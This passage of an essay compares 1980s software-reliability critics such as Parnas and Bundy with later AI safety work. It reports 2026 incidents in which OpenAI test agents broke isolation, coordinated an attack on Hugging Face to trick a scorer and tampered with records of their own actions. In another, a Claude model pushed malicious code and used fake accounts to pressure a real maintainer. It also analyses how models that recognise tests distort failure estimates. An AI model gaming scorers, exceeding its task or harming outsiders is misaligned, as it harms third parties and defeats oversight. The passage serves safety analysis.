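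The comparison with Parnas is only an analogy, since none of the three is known to have had him in mind, but it is useful for showing what a resignation can and can't do. Parnas made his case without secret information, in eight published essays that other specialists could check without trusting him. An employee who resigns from an AI company may have seen alarming results but be unable to publish them, in which case outsiders have to decide how much weight to give the resignation itself.

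There is also a reasonable argument for staying. People who leave gain independence but lose access to the models and any say over them, and if all the worried people leave, those who remain will be less worried on average. Kroll and colleagues think that critics need independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. Hardly anybody has all four. They also cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect because colleagues knew the disagreement was only a procedure. Sincere objections can also fail, as they did when managers launched Challenger despite the engineers' warnings.

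Their account also gives some support to Bengio's side. AI companies compete fiercely for leading researchers, who choose employers partly by how serious they seem about safety. A company that expects to lose good people over a decision has a reason to reconsider it. This pressure works only while researchers have better places to go, which is why a group like the one in Boston would be useful.

An outside assessor can be as independent as someone who has left and still have some of the access of someone who stayed. AI companies were slow to accept this. In December 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as part of a voluntary accord with the White House. This is a clear advance, but an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has some of the conflict of interest that troubled Parnas. So does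 a reviewer whose report the company can veto, as Anthropic could with METR's. Kaur wants independent evaluators to judge whether the tests were good enough to support the claims that companies base on them, and notes that better methods cannot remove the conflict of interest.

People in AI safety understood without CPSR's help that companies shouldn't assess their own work, and several outside groups were testing models well before 2026. But they lacked an assessor with the power that the Food and Drug Administration used against AECL. They might have asked for one earlier if they had known the history better. This might have made little difference, though, because regulators usually gain such powers after people have died.

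### Weapons

Weapons were the reliability critics' main reason to worry about software, but most early AI safety researchers treated them as one example among many, and their standard illustration was a cleaning robot. Thousands of AI researchers did sign a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, organised by the Future of Life Institute. But the letter dealt mainly with an arms race in cheap weapons that work well, and much less with weapons that fail.

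Engineers writing about software reliability in 1993 still considered military uses. Butler and Finelli listed arming nuclear warheads among the uses of software where lives were at stake. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because armies also need protection from the enemy. That protection tends to require advanced technology rather than the simple, conservative designs that help prevent accidents. An army may therefore have good reasons to accept an unreliable weapon, which makes it harder for an outsider to say how reliable the weapon needs to be.

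Khlaaf did more than almost anyone to bring the two subjects together. In 2024, Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that policymakers were so concerned about models helping someone make a biological weapon that they neglected the models' existing use in military surveillance and targeting. They wanted military systems kept separate from commercial models, partly because commercial models learn from personal data and from sources an enemy could tamper with. In 2025, Khlaaf and West added that AI companies and safety organisations were replacing established safety terms and limits with vaguer and weaker ones. They traced the established limits to the first risk analyses of nuclear systems during the Cold War.

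This is close to CPSR's old programme, with the important difference that Khlaaf could appeal to standards that engineers had since written. The argument is strongest for targeting, where a commercial model would have to meet requirements it wasn't designed for. The argument doesn't show that concern about biological weapons is misplaced, because a government can worry about both. Littlewood and Strigini's observation also suggests that some existing military requirements may be less demanding than Khlaaf's argument needs.

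The old argument became central to AI politics in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose. In a public statement, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, gave reliability as the main reason for the refusal on weapons. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but wrote that today's leading models were not reliable enough, and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the models. Amodei objected to mass surveillance because it threatened democratic freedoms, so more reliable models would not have answered that objection.

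The part of the dispute about weapons therefore rested on reliability, at least in Anthropic's account. The Pentagon was more concerned with who should decide. Amodei had helped write *Concrete Problems*, which cites none of the reliability critics, and ten years later he was making an argument much like theirs to the same department. Like Parnas, he did not object to weapons as such.

But Amodei's version is easier to satisfy than Parnas's. If models are not reliable enough yet, better ones may be, and by late 2026 they had already improved a great deal. Parnas asked how anybody could know that a system was reliable enough. The rule of three would not apply to a good record in exercises, because an enemy will try to create conditions that the exercises left out. A company that refuses because models are unreliable will eventually have to say what evidence would change its mind. Tests alone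 could not provide that evidence for a weapon that chooses its own targets in a war.

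## What the reliability critics missed by working apart

The reliability critics did pay attention to AI. Parnas kept speaking and writing about it for forty years after he left the SDI panel, and Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* collects articles and a book chapter from 1985 to 1987, including a piece for The Atlantic that explained AI and software reliability to readers with no technical training. The critics were mostly right about how far people should trust AI, but some of them badly underestimated what it would be able to do. They also did not foresee a failure that researchers were often observing by 2026, in which a system achieves its goal effectively but in a way its designers did not want.

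### What Parnas expected in 1985

One of the eight essays that Parnas sent with his resignation was about AI. He thought people used the term in two senses, one of which covered any program that solved a problem that had previously needed human intelligence. He had seen outstanding work of this kind, but it relied on ordinary scientific methods, and most of it was specific to the problem being solved. He found no general technique there that he could apply to SDI.

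At other times, people used "AI" to mean programs built from experts' rules of thumb, such as the expert systems that CPSR also criticised. Parnas considered these dangerous because the rules were incomplete and contradicted one another. Programmers added a new rule for each case the old ones didn't cover, until nobody could predict what the program would do. For SDI, there might also be no experts to ask, since Parnas doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

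A modern neural network learns from examples rather than from an expert's rules. But only the Soviet Union could have supplied examples of the decoys it would use in a real attack, so Parnas's conclusion about SDI still holds for neural networks. He had also looked for a general technique in AI and found none. That broader judgement has not held up as well, because by late 2026 developers were using much the same training methods to produce models that wrote software, proved theorems and held conversations.

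He was also sceptical of automatic programming, in which a person writes a specification and a computer produces the program. He said the phrase had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers already had. In the oldest paper he knew on the subject, from the 1940s, it meant a machine that punched the right holes in a paper tape when someone typed a short code. He did not expect anything substantially different to become practical for a system like SDI.

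People now describe a program in ordinary English and a language model writes it. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, calls writing these requests a form of requirements engineering, one of the hardest parts of software engineering. Parnas similarly wrote that automatic programming would not help SDI because nobody had the information to write a specification they could trust. A model that writes code very quickly doesn't supply that information.

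### Parnas on neural networks

Parnas returned to the subject in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), published in Neumann's "Inside Risks" series after Leveson, Neumann and others had commented on drafts. He wrote that programmers could use rules of thumb to choose among answers that are all acceptable, or to speed up a search that would reach the same result without them, and he called any other use untrustworthy. A navigation program, for example, could use a rule of thumb to decide which of two equally short routes to show first, because a bad guess would not produce a wrong route.

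Parnas remembered examining a thesis in 1967 on a program that appeared to understand drawings and typed questions about them. He asked to try it and repeatedly made it fail. The student's supervisor, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, objected that it "was not designed for antagonistic users". Parnas thought that any real system has to cope with careless and hostile users. Developers of language models have since had to deal with many users of both kinds.

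His warning about programs that almost always work has held up even better. Such a program can be dangerous, he wrote, because people learn to depend on it. They may not notice when it fails, and if they do, they may no longer be ready to manage without it. The developer who skims 60 changes from the hospital's coding agent is in this position.

But Parnas also wrote that neural networks could "perform simple tasks", that conventional programs were generally more efficient, and that there was no reason to think an artificial brain was a practical way to solve problems. The year before, a program that used neural networks had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Parnas cited the distorted letters that websites use to keep programs out as evidence that machines could not read well, although Google had announced in 2014 that its software could solve the hardest of these puzzles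 with 99.8 per cent accuracy.

Parnas was right that a neural network can't compute anything that a conventional program couldn't, since it runs on the same computers. This matters little if nobody knows how to write the conventional program. Programmers train networks to recognise faces or play Go because they can't write down good enough rules for either.

The column's three references date from 1950, 1966 and 1974. Most of its stories come from Parnas's years as a student and young professor in the 1960s. He seems to have formed his opinion of AI then and found little reason to revise it, whereas the neural networks that worried other people were only a few years old.

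A year later, in *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas (2018) accused AI researchers of a similar fault. He called AI a "clique" whose members read and met only one another, duplicated other people's work and used a vocabulary that outsiders couldn't follow. In an example from his earlier column, a researcher presented an image-processing method to an audience that included radar engineers, who recognised it as a special case of methods they already used. When they asked what was new, the researcher replied, "My methods are new in AI."

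This criticism was partly fair, since *Concrete Problems* had assumed that models might make errors independently, without citing Knight and Leveson's test of that assumption. But Parnas was also writing about neural networks without citing anyone who built them. He thought all of computer science, his own profession included, was dividing into cliques.

His slides for the 2018 talk end with the advice "Fear sloppiness, not power." In a reply to a reader's letter, which the ACM's magazine printed under the title *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, he made clear that he worried about programs not based on a sound mathematical model and did not share other people's fear that AI would make humans superfluous.

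Parnas (2025) still held this view in *Regulation of AI and Other Untrustworthy Software*, where he told a software engineering conference in Ottawa that AI software "always will be" untrustworthy. He thought it would be very hard to regulate AI as such, and wanted stricter rules for all critical software instead. Nobody would then have to define AI, and the rules would probably cover the hospital's agent. But rules that apply only to critical uses could easily miss a model that does damage while somebody is testing it, as happened twice in July 2026.

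### Bundy and the machines that were "too dumb"

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, had also opposed SDI in the 1980s. Eight months before Parnas's column, he drew on that experience in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (Bundy, 2017) to answer people who feared superintelligence. He argued that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb.

Bundy thought there were many kinds of intelligence, not a single scale on which machines are climbing towards humans and past them. He saw AI systems as extremely good at very narrow tasks and useless at everything else. The best chess program couldn't drive a car, and the Go program that beat Lee Sedol needed a person to place its stones. People who see a machine win at Go may assume it is clever in other ways and rely on it for things it can't do. A medical program might then recommend the wrong treatment for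 a disease it wasn't designed to handle. Bundy thought such mistakes threatened individuals but not humanity.

Bundy allowed one exception, that a dumb machine could threaten humanity if people were stupid enough to let it use weapons of mass destruction. He thought SDI had come close to this. The system would have had seconds to respond, so no human could have checked its decisions, and he thought the most likely result was a false alarm that started the war the system was supposed to prevent. He recalled that British defence scientists working on SDI had admitted to a group from Edinburgh that they agreed.

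At least one reliability critic considered the fear of superintelligence and rejected it in print, but he was mainly rejecting a forecast. He cited I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion and Ray Kurzweil on the singularity, but nothing by Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Russell on machines with the wrong goals. He accepted that artificial general intelligence was possible in principle, and wrote that after so many cycles of hype he was not holding his breath. He did not discuss how such a machine would behave if somebody built it, so his case against worrying depended on AI remaining narrow.

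By late 2026 a single AI model could write software, work on advanced mathematics and answer medical questions. Bundy had expected a "zoo" of specialised machines, with people directing them and taking over when a task was beyond them. He was right that machines' abilities would be uneven, and his point about SDI still holds, because a machine that controls nuclear weapons can be dangerous without being clever.

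As a remedy, Bundy proposed that designers give an AI system a model of its own limits, so that it can recognise when it is outside them and warn its users. This assumes that a system which can tell it shouldn't do something will hold back or ask for help.

### Agents that worked on the scorer

Evidence against this assumption was accumulating by 2025. METR (2025) reported that AI systems had cheated in its tests while aware that users would not want them to. A much larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

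According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, even though they recognised that it was outside their task. They seemed to want mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers. One agent did much of the coordinating, which Bundy had expected people to do.

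The attack also grew out of a false belief. The agents soon had a general way to cheat, but they thought the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they spent days looking for a way around this check. METR understands that OpenAI had never put the check in place, so the first method would have worked. In 2013 Yudkowsky had played down the danger of false beliefs, arguing that a machine with one would notice its mistake or stop working. Here the false belief made a bad aim more harmful because it gave the agents a reason to keep looking.

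METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same work by one of the investigators, adds that the agents under investigation seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans. They did try to tamper with records of their own actions, mostly to fool the scorer, but this could still mislead people who later rely on those records.

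The critics had no good name for this failure. Parnas's essays on SDI covered wrong assumptions about the enemy, missed deadlines, broken components and mistakes in the specification. He distrusted programs built on rules of thumb because they would sometimes get the wrong answer. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, were dangerous because they were good at finding ways to reach their goals.

His advice to fear sloppiness rather than power fits only half of the case. OpenAI was careless in setting impossible tasks and not keeping the agents apart. But the attack on another company also required capable agents, because weaker ones would have just failed at the tasks.

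### A model that could describe the harm

The other case from July 2026 happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the UK AI Safety Institute. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. It had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

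Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the episode in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. In AISI's replays, telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results with models from other companies.

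This counts against Bundy's remedy, because the model could identify what was wrong with the attack, which is roughly the knowledge he wanted designers to build in, and it attacked anyway. The result also complicates a contrast that Parnas drew in 2017. He wrote that people can use rules of thumb safely because most people won't do something stupid just because a rule suggests it, whereas a computer carries out its program without question. Mythos 5 could question what it was doing, but its answers often had little influence on its actions.

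A more charitable explanation is that the model sincerely believed it was attacking a simulation, and that it considered the same facts more carefully when asked directly. Even so, a sincere belief does little to protect people if the model holds it for bad reasons and it happens to permit what the model was going to do. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

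### When the result depends on the test

Reliability engineers usually think of a software fault as sitting in the program until a certain input triggers it. The timing fault in the Therac-25 was there whether or not anybody was checking. If the physicist typed quickly enough, the machine failed for him just as it had for the operator. This is why a random sample of tests can provide evidence about how software will behave in use.

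If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, its failure rate in testing no longer predicts its failure rate in real use. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 50 tasks that it takes to be real, and never in a task that it takes to be a test. It recognises 95 per cent of tests. If a developer runs 3,000 tests, the model will take 150 of them to be real and do something harmful in about three. The developer will estimate a rate of one in 1,000, which is 20 times too low. If the model recognised every test, the developer would see no harmful actions, and running more tests would not correct the estimate.

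In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 often justified attacking by saying that it was in a simulation. This suggests that tests can also overstate the danger, since a model like it might behave worse in tests than in use. That would be reassuring only if the model could reliably tell tests from real use, but in July it treated real people as simulated ones.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. More replays without attacks would fit both explanations.

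Engineers did have some experience of software that recognises a test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. Investigators could look for the instructions and the people responsible because somebody at the company had written that software on purpose, whereas nobody at Anthropic wrote an instruction telling Mythos 5 to treat strangers as simulations.

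Agents can also affect one another's behaviour. METR found that OpenAI's agents used their message board largely to share ways to cheat, so an agent that arrived late could start from what the others had worked out. Some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own task because the results would help the rest.

Sharing of this kind is a problem for any system that relies on a vote among several agents to be reliable. Suppose each of three agents cheats 2 per cent of the time. If they cheat independently, at least two of them will cheat on the same task about 0.12 per cent of the time. Now suppose they can see one another's work, and when one cheats successfully, each of the others copies it 90 per cent of the time. At least one agent will start cheating in about 5.9 per cent of tasks, and at least one other will almost always join it. A majority will then cheat about 50 times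 as often as if the agents were independent, and nearly three times as often as a single agent would.

The programs that Knight and Leveson tested also failed together, but they did not watch one another and copy what seemed to succeed.

### How much the older ideas cover

The critics' defenders have two good replies. The first is that Smith had already described the gap between what designers write down and what they want. OpenAI wanted agents to show what they could do, but it measured whether a scorer gave them a pass. An agent that tries to get a pass exposes a bad specification, much as Smith's factoring program did when it returned 1 and 14.

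This reply works fairly well for the Hugging Face attack, although Smith did not foresee how hard a machine might search for such gaps. It works less well for the incident at AISI. Smith's remedy for a missing fact is to notice it and add it, as the designers at Thule might have added the moon. AISI's researchers did add the missing fact, that the target was a real person, but the attacks continued. A better description of the world doesn't help much if the system can already describe the harm and that description has little effect on what it does.

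The other reply comes from system safety, which has long dealt with accidents in which no component fails. An analyst following Leveson's method would write down the hazard, that a system under test acts on people outside the test, and block every route by which it could. The analyst would not need to know why an agent might attack a stranger. AISI likewise wrote after the incident that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The reply is strong because these precautions would probably have protected both Hugging Face and the maintainer, and reliability engineers would have insisted on them years earlier.

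Anyone who had drawn Leveson's map of control for OpenAI's test would have shown separate agents, each with its own task, but within days some of the agents had added a way to communicate and a coordinator. An analyst can allow for this by assuming that any agent might reach any other, but the map is then little help in predicting how the system will behave, and safety depends entirely on the outer barrier.

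Barriers are also much better suited to tests than to ordinary work. AISI can disconnect its tests from the internet, but a company that buys an agent to deal with suppliers, answer customers or contribute to other people's software can't disconnect it without making it useless. The company can restrict what the agent does and check some of its actions, but it also has to care whether the agent is inclined to harm people, which is the problem alignment researchers have been working on.

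Some of the critics' successors have taken up this harder case. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from the established principles for dangerous computer systems, including that testing alone is insufficient, and ask how they apply to machine learning. Parnas might have done the same in 2017 if he had thought neural networks could do more than simple tasks.

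Parnas already had most of the argument. His case against SDI included an intelligent opponent who would study the system and choose the conditions in which it had to work. He assumed this opponent would be in Moscow. If the opponent might instead be one of the system's own components, there is even less reason to trust a good record in tests.
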